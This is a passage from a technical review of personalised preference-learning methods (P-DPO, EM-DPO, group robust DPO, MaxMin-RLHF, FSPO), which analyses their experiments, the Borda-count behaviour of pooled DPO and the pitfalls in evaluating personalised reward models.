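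| Method | All pairs | Majority workers | Minority workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled DPO | 59% | 75% | 25% |
| P-DPO with offsets ($T_u = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$) | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Same, one soft token | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| Same, $\alpha = 1$ | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| Same, $e_0$ not added to the offsets | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| P-DPO with 5 shared vectors | 91% | 89% | 95% |
| P-DPO with 2 shared vectors | 73% | 82% | 51% |

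P-DPO recovered the minority's preference almost completely. It also helped the majority, because contradictory pairs no longer offset theirs. On workers whose feedback was not used in training, pooled DPO and every version of P-DPO scored 55%. A model that always chose the longer summary would have scored about 64%, because that share of these workers' pairs came from people who preferred longer summaries. The generic embedding, like pooled DPO, had therefore learned the majority's rule only partly.

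Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gave the best results for seen workers, which makes sense because all of the training then goes into predicting their choices. But accuracy on unseen workers fluctuated widely during training, so the final 55% depended partly on when training stopped. This accuracy stayed steady with $\alpha = 0.5$. Adding $e_0$ to each user's offset made learning faster.

The poor result with two shared vectors is harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater flexibility of a larger $K$, but flexibility can't have been the limit here, because these workers have exactly two tastes and two vectors are enough to represent both. More likely, training had trouble finding the right solution. The minority's average of 51% had a standard error of 9 points, which suggests that the model fitted some of the three workers and failed on others. Accuracy also rose more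 slowly than in the other versions. It seems wise to set $K$ well above the number of distinct tastes one expects.

With 40 workers, 14 of them in the minority, P-DPO with offsets scored 93% on seen workers and pooled DPO scored 55%. This run also gives some idea of how much data the method needs. The 30 added workers had supplied only about 490 training pairs each, compared with about 2,300 for each of the original ten, but average accuracy per worker was at least 92% in both groups. Even 490 pairs is at least sixteen times what a PRISM participant provides, and length is a simple preference to learn.

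### Empty summaries

P-DPO produced empty summaries for the workers who always preferred shorter text, a problem that accuracy does not reveal.

Taken to its limit, a preference for shorter summaries favours an empty one, though a real person who likes short summaries would presumably still want some text. When the workers' choices are pooled, the 70–30 split corresponds to a finite reward gap of 0.85, which limits how far training pushes the model towards brevity. When the model is given each worker's identity, each worker's split is 100–0. No finite gap fits that split, so the loss keeps falling as the model moves further towards brevity, until training ends.

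Real users are less consistent than these artificial workers, but with only twenty or thirty pairs each, many will by chance have made the same kind of choice every time. Personalised training is therefore more prone to this problem than pooled training. One remedy is the personalised version of IPO that Li and colleagues write out. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios and penalises the model for overshooting it. A larger $\beta$ or fewer passes over the data should also help. Developers should still read what the model writes for the users with the most one-sided feedback.

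### The same workers' real choices

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, tested P-DPO on the actual choices of the ten TL;DR workers, and its results were much weaker.

| | Seen workers | Unseen workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled DPO | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| P-DPO with offsets, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| P-DPO with offsets, $\alpha = 1$ | 60.1% | 60.5% |

The gain was 0.9 points for seen workers, or about 42 of 4,921 comparisons, and 1.0 points for unseen workers, although the model had no information about them. Because unseen workers gained just as much, the improvement can't come from learned individual tastes. It might come from the extra soft tokens, the second term in the loss or chance.

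With $\alpha = 1$, P-DPO did slightly worse than pooled DPO, the opposite of what happened with artificial choices. Li and colleagues suggest that the generic term stops the user model from overfitting to individuals, and overfitting is indeed a greater risk when choices are noisy.

These figures are limited evidence, because that version used one soft token per user and one pass over the data, and the workers agreed on most pairs, which left little for personalisation to gain. When Dong and colleagues later tested the reward-model version on five of the TL;DR workers, it scored highest, but nearly all the methods they compared did about equally well. The contrast still matters because, with the same ten workers, the method gained 32 points when the researchers invented the disagreement but less than one point when they didn't.

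Li and colleagues revised the paper twice. The July 2024 version added the artificial length preferences and a test on P-SOUPS, and the December 2024 version contains a test on PRISM.

### P-SOUPS

The P-SOUPS test used general instructions rather than summaries. Each of the six simulated users had one fixed preference about difficulty, amount of detail or tone. GPT-4 made all of the choices, between 8,200 and 9,400 for each user. Li and colleagues trained Tulu 7B, an open instruction-following model, with $\beta = 0.1$. P-DPO had to infer each preference from the choices and a user identifier.

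In comparisons run with the dataset's own evaluation code, P-DPO's answers won more often than those of non-personalised models, as should be true of any method that can tell the six users apart. The test shows that soft tokens can carry preferences about tone and difficulty as well as length, and that these preferences affect what the model writes. But each simulated user supplied several hundred times as much feedback as a PRISM participant and never made a mistake.

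### The PRISM test

PRISM provided data from real people who differed from one another. Li and colleagues excluded some participants from training and held out some of the other participants' conversations, which left 6,431 samples for training and 3,982 for testing. To judge the results, they had GPT-4o play the role of individual participants.

GPT-4o's prompt contained the participant's age, gender, education, employment and other details, their self-description, what they expected from an AI system, their comments on responses they had chosen, and the attributes that mattered most to them. It also contained examples of their past choices. GPT-4o had to reason about two new responses, then pick one or declare a tie.

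The versions of P-DPO with profile text had win rates of 60–66% against pooled DPO, which also received the text. These figures come from 76 samples, from 20 participants. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error at the 95% level is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{76}} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 points either way. A measured 60% is compatible with anything from 49% to 71%, and 66% with anything from 55% to 77%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the 76 samples as independent, while nearly four came from each participant on average. If P-DPO happens to suit one person particularly well, that person's samples will all tend to go the same way.

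The win rate also counts a tie as a win for both models, so 50% is not the point at which they are equal. Let $t$ be the share of ties. If the models win equally often, each wins outright in $(1-t)/2$ of the comparisons and gets credit for the ties too:

$$\text{win rate at parity} = \frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If ties count as wins and make up 20% of comparisons, two equally good models will each have a win rate of 60%. For P-DPO to have won more comparisons than it lost, ties must have made up less than 20% of the total at a win rate of 60%, and less than 32% at a win rate of 66%. A better test would count a tie as half a win for each side, so that equally good models each score 50%, or would report wins, losses and ties separately.

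Li and colleagues also tested P-DPO without profile text on the same 20 participants, and its win rate was 51.3%. That is 39 of the 76 samples, including any ties, and pooled DPO won the other 37. Three ties among the 39 would put P-DPO behind. In a larger test with 70 participants, the version without text had a win rate of 65.4%, so it was ahead unless ties exceeded 31% of samples. If those participants supplied samples at the same rate as the first 20, there were about 266 samples, and the margin of error was about 6 points.

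This larger test is the paper's best evidence that P-DPO can learn something useful from PRISM participants' choices alone. The jump from 51% to 65% also shows that a single result from 20 people is unreliable, so the small test can't establish that profile text helps, even though the versions with text did 9 to 15 points better in it.

Pooled DPO may also have been a weak baseline. It won 42% of comparisons with the responses that participants had chosen in the original PRISM conversations, even counting ties as wins. Those responses had an advantage, because each was a participant's favourite among several and the judge, GPT-4o, was imitating that participant. But they came from models of 2023 or earlier, so pooled DPO should ideally have done better.

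One of the published examples shows how uncertain such judgements are. A participant who had said in the survey that an AI should be friendly and a good listener wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. Pooled DPO's reply acknowledged the opinion, then went off topic and offered creative writing and word games. P-DPO's reply said that views on drinking vary with culture and upbringing, and asked whether the participant wanted to say more. Li and colleagues consider this the best answer and find the original response, a short warning to drink in moderation, too preachy. But the participant had picked that original response. The alternatives may have been worse, or the participant may not have minded the preaching. Only the participant could say which. When PRISM participants judged P-DPO themselves, in PRISM-X, its advantage over pooled DPO was small.

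### New users and new feedback

In all of these experiments, unseen users got the generic embedding. For them, P-DPO is roughly a pooled model, and only profile text can personalise its answers. Dong and colleagues therefore class the reward-model version among the methods that don't inherently support new users with little feedback.

Nothing in the design rules out learning a new user's embedding later, however. The developer can freeze the language model and the shared vectors and fit only the new user's weights, using the personal term of the loss. How much needs retraining depends on what has changed:

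| Change | What to train | What can stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new user gives some feedback | That user's $K$ weights | Language model, shared vectors, other users |
| A seen user gives more feedback | That user's weights again | The same |
| Many users have tastes that the shared vectors can't express | Shared vectors, LoRA correction and everyone's weights | The starting model |
| The developer moves to a different starting model | Everything | Nothing |

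The first two jobs involve only a handful of numbers, but each step still runs the whole language model forwards and backwards, so they take much longer than PReF's regression. With few pairs, it makes sense to start from the seen users' average weights and penalise large moves away from them, as with the reward models. Li and colleagues' tests don't show how well this works or how many pairs it takes. A developer should check this by leaving some users out of the main training, fitting their weights on part of their feedback and testing on the rest.

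The last two jobs require the original feedback from all users, because weights fitted to one set of shared vectors can't be used with another. The developer therefore has to keep the raw pairs, which may be a privacy problem. Deleting a user's weights removes that user's embedding, but their pairs still influence the shared vectors and the LoRA correction.

After training, P-DPO needs little extra storage or computation for each user. With the PRISM-X settings, the system stores ten weights per person and adds ten soft tokens to each prompt, whereas Kirk and colleagues' written profiles averaged between 175 and 581 tokens. All users share one set of network weights, so a server can answer several of them in the same batch. But the developer needs a model that accepts vectors as input, which rules out most commercial models available only through a text API.

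*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a shared model that takes the user as an input, but replaces the embedding $e_u$ with a written summary $z_u$. A second language model writes the summary from whatever information the system has about the user, such as past choices or a profile. The loss for a pair is the personal term of P-DPO with $\pi(y \mid x, z_u)$ in place of $\pi(y \mid x, e_u)$.

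Sampling words isn't differentiable, so gradients from the loss can't train the summary writer directly, as they can soft tokens. POPI uses reinforcement learning instead, as PLUS does. The writer produces several summaries for each user, and each receives a reward equal to the negative of the loss when that summary is used. A KL penalty keeps the writer close to its initial state, so the summaries stay readable. They also became shorter during training, although nothing in the objective penalises length.

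After this stage, the developer can train the answering model on the same loss or leave it alone. Adding a new user requires no training, because the writer only has to read that person's history once. Chen and colleagues found that the summaries generally also worked with other models, including commercial ones behind an API, so the developer can change models without starting again. P-DPO's embeddings can't be transferred, because soft tokens only work with the model they were trained with.

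## DPO variants for unlabelled groups and for the worst-off group

P-DPO requires each user to be identified, both in training and when the model answers them. Other variants of DPO change the objective instead of adding a user embedding. Some look for groups of like-minded users in data without group labels, and others try to make sure that no group is badly served. Both approaches respond to the majority-vote problem, but pooling feedback can also give the wrong answer even to a developer who only cares about the average user.

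### How pooling can get the average wrong

Suppose 70% of people have a reward gap of −1 between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, so they mildly prefer $y_2$. The other 30% have a gap of +4 and strongly prefer $y_1$. The mean gap is

$$0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 4 = +0.5$$

so $y_1$ has the higher average reward. But a pooled model learns how often people choose $y_1$, which is

$$0.7\,\sigma(-1) + 0.3\,\sigma(4) \approx 0.7 \times 0.27 + 0.3 \times 0.98 \approx 0.48$$

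This corresponds to a gap of about −0.07, so training slightly favours $y_2$, the response with the lower mean reward. This happens because the logistic function flattens at large gaps. People with a gap of 4 already choose $y_1$ 98% of the time, so an even stronger preference would barely raise that percentage.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what a reward gap measures. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may differ from how much they care. Someone might consistently pick the answer with fewer spelling mistakes while hardly caring about them. Average reward is a sensible target only if people choose most consistently when they care most about the difference.

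*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which preferences really do differ in intensity. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose a lot as a result, for a small gain to the majority.

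They also showed that, in general, a pooled reward model trained on unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The count is named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in essentially the same way. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example, because people disagree far more about that information than about other content.

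Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO's implicit reward follows the Borda count too. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives people see. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of those sampled reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option came up could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. So in a dataset like PRISM, the choice of models that supply the responses partly determines which response pooled DPO will favour.

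The Borda count can also favour a response that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of people give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short, and the rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and for short summaries and 1 for medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. The effect is tiny in this example because the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others.

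*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests building other voting rules into preference training. One option is Condorcet's rule, which picks the response that beats every other one head to head. In the averaging example it would still pick $y_2$, because it also counts votes without regard to how strong each preference is.

### What annotator information can fix

No method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. People choose $y_1$ 48% of the time both in the population above, where the mean gap is +0.5, and in one where everybody has a gap of −0.07. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such ambiguities are unavoidable when people never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

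Linking two judgements by the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If one person judges this pair twice, with independent errors, they choose $y_1$ both times with probability $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$ in the uniform population. In the mixed population, the probability is $0.7 \times 0.27^2 + 0.3 \times 0.98^2 \approx 0.34$, which is higher because people differ. Shirali and colleagues train a network on linked judgements of different pairs to estimate this probability, so nobody has to judge a pair twice.

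They then correct DPO's prediction of how often people will choose $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(h) + \frac{c}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here $h$ is the gap in DPO's implicit reward, $V$ is the variance of people's reward gaps, and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has $c = 0$, and the theoretically recommended value is $c = 1$. In the example, a model with the correct mean gap of 0.5 predicts that people will choose $y_1$ 62% of the time, but they choose it only 48% of the time, so ordinary DPO lowers the gap. With the true variance of 5.25, the corrected prediction is 47%, which would leave the model close to the correct mean gap.

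Estimating $V$ is harder. The estimator divides the variance in people's chances of choosing $y_1$, here $0.34 - 0.23 \approx 0.11$, by $\sigma'(h)^2$. This gives about 1.9 instead of 5.25, because the logistic curve is flat at the extremes, where large differences in people's preferences produce only small differences in those chances. With this estimate, the prediction falls only to 57%. The underestimate may be why values of $c$ above 1 worked better in the researchers' simulations.

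The most informative data would have someone of every type judge every pair. Dividing the chance that all types choose $y_1$ by the chance that all choose $y_2$ gives

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$. Among unanimous pairs, the odds therefore depend only on the sum of the gaps. With $U$ types, the sum is $U$ times the average, so a developer can recover the average by training on these pairs alone and replacing $\sigma(h)$ in the DPO loss with $\sigma(Uh)$.

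However, it discards every pair on which anyone disagrees. If ten types each chose at random, only 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any loss that depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to its responses.

They tested the loss on Llama 3 8B with prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Pooled DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and the unanimity loss raised this to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair, as they would with real annotators who disagreed. An ordinary pooled reward model reached 89.6% on the same task, so using an explicit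 reward model instead of DPO helped far more than the unanimity loss did.

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method. The developer learns a reward model for each type, averages the rewards, relabels all the pairs using that average and runs ordinary DPO. This uses all the data, but it requires enough feedback from each type to learn its rewards.

If there are no identifiers, a developer can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. By the model's estimate, missing information accounted for 47% of the variation in reward after training on both kinds of judgement, compared with 11% or 23% after training on only one. They also tried a version that outputs a full distribution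 of scores and ranked responses by its lowest percentile, which penalises responses that some annotators might strongly dislike. This method ranked the harmful answer higher for 13% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The variances should be treated only as warnings, because they depend on the assumption that a response's score varies independently of its rival's.

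### EM-DPO: finding hidden groups

EM-DPO searches for groups directly. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that each user belongs to one of $K$ types and train a separate policy for each type. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two steps to fit a mixture when nobody has recorded which component each observation came from.

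1. **Estimate memberships.** The probability that user $u$ belongs to type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{u,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the type's share of users and $P_k$ is the probability that policy $k$'s implicit reward gives to each of the user's choices.

2. **Train the policies.** Each policy trains on everyone's pairs with a DPO loss, and user $u$'s pairs have weight $\gamma_{u,k}$ in the loss for policy $k$. The new $\eta_k$ is the average of the memberships.

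Suppose two types of user are equally common, and one user has made three choices. The first type's policy gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with a product of 0.504. The second type's policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, with a product of 0.06. The user's membership of the first type is $0.504/0.564 \approx 0.89$, so 89% of the weight of their pairs goes to the first policy.

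If all the policies started identical, with equal memberships, they would receive identical updates and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough clustering of users. They list as a limitation that the result can depend on this starting point.

The method needs a record of which user made each choice, but no group labels. A new user's few choices can go into the membership formula without further training. The drawback is having to train and store $K$ policies, although these can share some weights.

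### Whether binary comparisons can reveal the groups

In the version published in 2026, subtitled "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices among three responses can identify the types, but choices between two can't, however many users there are.

The proof considers a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half. Given any pair of responses, 50% choose each, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Choices among three responses can distinguish the two populations. If half the people give a short, a medium and a long answer rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half reverse them, 44% pick the short answer, 12% the medium and 44% the long, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time.

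The proof covers only one comparison per user. The paper's summary claims more broadly that any finite number of comparisons per user is insufficient, but the counterexample fails with two comparisons per user. When asked twice, someone with a reward gap of 2 between two responses gives the same answer both times 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who is indifferent. The paper itself notes that many varied comparisons from one user are enough to determine that user's rewards, though the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model. "Necessity" is therefore too strong for a dataset like PRISM, in which each participant made many comparisons.

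Asking people for their favourite among three or more responses still takes little effort and is informative. PRISM already records a favourite among up to four responses in its opening turns, and EM-DPO can train on such choices directly. But the identification result assumes that the prompts and responses people see are unrelated to their tastes, which is doubtful for PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts.

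"Ternary" can also mean a third answer, "neither", to a choice between two responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that letting people abstain can reveal how many had no clear preference, which anonymous forced choices can't do. The "neither" option therefore helps to separate disagreement from indifference, whereas a choice among three responses helps to separate opposing tastes.

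### What EM-DPO gained

Chidambaram and colleagues built one test to match their proof. They simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made only one choice, picking the phrase that suited their personality. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
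| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO with the true labels | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses helped the two opposing personalities, as the theory predicts. However, EM-DPO still scored far below the result with true labels and made the third personality slightly worse off.

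The other test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. In it, 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions according to their country's distribution of opinion. EM-DPO's accuracy was 2.9 points higher than pooled DPO's for Britain and 1.3 higher for Pakistan, but 1.7 lower for Indonesia and 0.7 lower for Mexico. Weighted by each country's share of the data, the average gain is about 0.3 points. Even this figure is biased in EM-DPO's favour, because the best policy for each country was chosen using the same data on which its accuracy was then measured.

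Separate models trained with the true country labels gained only about 0.9 points over pooled DPO, so there was little group structure for EM-DPO to find. People within each country disagree so much that country poorly predicts an individual's answer. EM-DPO clearly increased the reward margins, the average gaps in reward between winning and losing responses, but a larger margin on a pair the model already ranks correctly doesn't improve accuracy.

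### Group robust preference optimisation

When the groups are known, a developer can train directly for the one that the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the largest loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{g} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. The method's initials, GRPO, are also those of group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt.

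The algorithm gives each group a weight, because training only on the worst group at each moment would make the model swing back and forth between groups. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.7 and 0.4 and a step size of 1, the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. A group whose loss stays high gains more and more influence.

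Ramesh and colleagues also put the name of the group in the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. A sufficiently flexible model could then minimise every group's loss at once. They show that the ideal policy in this case is the same with or without the worst-case objective. Reweighting matters only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. If the developer leaves the group out of the prompt, the same loss produces a single compromise for everyone.

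In their main experiment, they trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. They used IPO instead of DPO. In plots averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The task was narrow, since the model only had to output the letter of an answer. They also always treated a country's most popular answer as the winner, which removed all disagreement within countries.

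In synthetic tests where groups differed only in size, the simpler method of weighting each group's examples in inverse proportion to the group's size did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method had a clear advantage when some groups were also harder to learn. But it sometimes overfitted, and in one set of tests robust IPO chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

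A group can also have a high loss without being badly served. If its members choose almost at random, no model can bring their DPO loss much below 0.69, the value for a coin toss. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to them for no gain, and groups with learnable preferences would suffer. Developers should first check each group's self-consistency, or compare its loss with that of a model trained on that group alone.

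### MaxMin-RLHF and the problem of comparing rewards

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced, applies the worst-off principle to explicit reward models. It first sorts users into $K$ groups, each with its own reward model, and then trains one language model with reinforcement learning. At each step, it finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and updates the model to raise that group's reward:

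$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The main experiment used the opposing preferences from P-SOUPS, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and acted as the judge. A single reward model trained on ten majority users for every minority user was right on 72% of majority pairs and 42% of minority pairs. When trained on equal numbers of majority and minority users, it was right on 67% and 70%.

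Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu 2 7B and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The table averages their win rates over the three pairs of opposing preferences.

| Training | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward, 10:1 data | 55% | 45% |
| Single reward, 1:1 data | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from users split evenly between the two groups, so the 1:1 row is the fair comparison. Most of the second group's improvement over the 10:1 row came from balancing the data. The remaining 4 points are weak evidence, because each win rate came from only about 50 prompts.

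The max-min objective also has a theoretical problem, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group looks worst off, even though it leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged. Suppose group A gives a long answer a reward of 2 and a short one 0, while group B gives them 0 and 1. If we add 5 to all of B's rewards, A becomes the worse-off group and the objective picks the long answer. If we add 5 to A's rewards instead, B becomes the worse-off group and the objective picks the short answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this kind of ambiguity.

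Regret avoids this problem. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so any constant in the group's reward cancels. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine EM-DPO's policies into a single model, repeatedly running weighted DPO and raising the weight of groups with high regret. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. But EM-DPO supplied both the groups and the rewards in this calculation, so if it found the wrong groups, low regret would not show that the real ones were well served.

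Max-min training also requires the developer to keep several reward models and run reinforcement learning. *MPO* (2025) proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step instead, which takes less compute. It also points out that the max-min objective is a weighted sum of rewards whose weights are always the least favourable to the policy.

### FSPO: past choices in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) serves individuals and doesn't assign them to groups. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put a handful of the user's past choices in the prompt and train the model to make use of them. Each training step draws a user, a few of that user's labelled pairs $D$ and one further pair that isn't in $D$. With the IPO loss, the model minimises

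$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h(x,y_w,y_l \mid D) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio of the winner minus that of the loser, with $D$ in the prompt. Because the model practises on many users, it learns how to infer a taste from examples. This is called meta-learning. Dong and colleagues got results close to guessing when they showed a language model three past choices, but they hadn't trained that model for the task.

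The training data needs user identifiers so that all the choices in a prompt come from one person. A new user only has to supply a few choices, which are all that needs to be stored, and nothing has to be fitted for that user. Including the choices makes the prompt for every answer longer. $N$ binary choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, or 32 for five choices, and fewer if people make mistakes.

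A model trained with FSPO can also write a description of the user first, then answer with both the description and the user's choices in the prompt. Training it to do this requires users whose true descriptions are known, which is easy to arrange with simulated users.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences. To get varied responses, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. When a simulated user's description was too vague to settle a choice, they added detail until the choice was clear. They tested FSPO with up to 1,500 simulated users on reviews, explanations for different levels of education and general questions. FSPO's answers won 87% of comparisons with an unpersonalised model. They won 70% in a study with real people on general questions.

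Training on simulated users still produced answers that real users preferred, which is notable because it largely avoids the shortage of real feedback. But the comparison was with models that had no information about the user, so the win rates include any general effect of the training on answer quality. The baseline equivalent to pooled DPO would be a model trained on the same synthetic pairs without the users' past choices.

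### Serving each person or finding one compromise

The methods differ in what they need to know and in how many kinds of user they can serve differently.

| Method | Information for training | Information when answering | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected DPO (Shirali and colleagues) | Which judgements share an author | None | One policy for the average user |
| EM-DPO | Which judgements share an author | A few choices, to pick a policy | $K$ policies, which regret can combine into one |
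| Group robust preference optimisation | Each user's group | The user's group | One model that answers groups differently |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which judgements share an author | None | One compromise policy |
| FSPO | Which judgements share an author | A few choices | One model that answers individuals differently |

A compromise is the only option when the system can't tell who is asking, or when several people will read the same answer. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. It also takes less work to test, since there is only one model to check.

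How good a compromise can be depends on whether any response suits everyone. If one does, personalisation is unnecessary. Chakraborty and colleagues set up a small experiment with film reviews in which 80% of users preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short, which suited both groups.

When two groups have opposed tastes, a compromise helps one at a large loss to the other. In the example of the 70–30 split over length, the max-min policy gives long answers half the time if both groups value their preferred length equally. Compared with always giving long answers, this raises the minority's chance of getting its preferred length from 0 to 50%, but lowers the majority's from 100% to 50% and the average across all users from 70% to 50%. The strongest argument for personalisation is that it avoids this trade-off.

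Protecting the worst-off group also gives a great deal of power to whoever draws the groups. A few people with extreme tastes can determine the whole policy if they are counted as a group, but otherwise have almost no influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences even under the Borda count. A max-min rule probably makes this worse, because it gives more weight to groups that appear badly served.

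Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise in which the loss is $(1-\chi)$ times the average over groups plus $\chi$ times the worst group's loss. Setting $\chi = 0$ optimises the average, and setting $\chi = 1$ optimises only for the worst-off group. They leave the choice of $\chi$ open. Preference data cannot settle it, because it depends on how much worse the developer is willing to serve most users in order to help a few.

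A product can also use both approaches. New users have given no feedback, so they need a default that few of them will dislike. A worst-group loss is a reasonable way to train one. Once a user has made enough choices, the system can move from the default towards their preferences.

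## Testing personalised reward models on users' held-out choices

The easiest way to test whether a personalised model improves on a default is to hide some of each user's choices during training, called held-out choices, and check whether the model can predict them. The test needs no new responses or judges, and the users' own choices serve as the correct answers. The reward model scores both responses in each held-out pair, and it is right if the user's preferred response gets the higher score. The same test works for a DPO or P-DPO model, using its implicit reward.

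A pooled model has to predict the same hidden choices, because only the difference between the two accuracies shows what personalisation added. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect this difference. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden pairs, of which the personalised model alone gets 80 right and the pooled model alone gets 60 right. The personalised model is 2 points ahead, and the 95% margin of error on that lead is

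$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{80+60}}{1000} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, so the lead could be chance. Most papers give a separate margin for each model's accuracy, which would be about 3 points here and makes small differences harder to judge. The true margin is probably wider if each user supplied many of the pairs.

### Choices that change the result

**How to split the data.** Splitting by pair can leak information about test choices into the training set. Suppose a participant's favourite response to a prompt appears in three pairs, and a random 20% of all pairs go into the test set. If one of the three is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set, where the model can learn that this response won.

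Yu and colleagues split the data this way when they tested EXACT, their method of looking up attributes from similar past prompts. It scored 66–67% on PRISM, compared with 55–59% for putting the user's past choices in the prompt and 50–59% for a separate reward model per user. They also didn't compare EXACT with a pooled reward model, and each of their three samples contained only ten users and about 40 hidden pairs. Chance alone should make accuracy vary by about 7 points between samples that small, so it is hard to explain why the published standard deviations for EXACT are below 1 point.

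Splitting by conversation avoids the leak. Training on a user's earlier conversations and testing on later ones is better still, because a deployed system also has to predict later choices from earlier ones. A split by user instead measures how well the method works for people who joined after the main training. A few of each new user's choices are used to fit their weights or embedding, and the rest are kept for testing.

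**Which pairs to keep.** Removing pairs that contain one obviously bad response makes the test more sensitive to differences between models, but the unfiltered test is closer to the difference users would notice. Suppose 40% of pairs are easy in this way, and every model gets 95% of them right. On the remaining pairs, a pooled model scores 60% and a personalised one 65%. Over all the pairs, they score 74% and 77%, so removing the easy pairs widens the gap from 3 points to 5.

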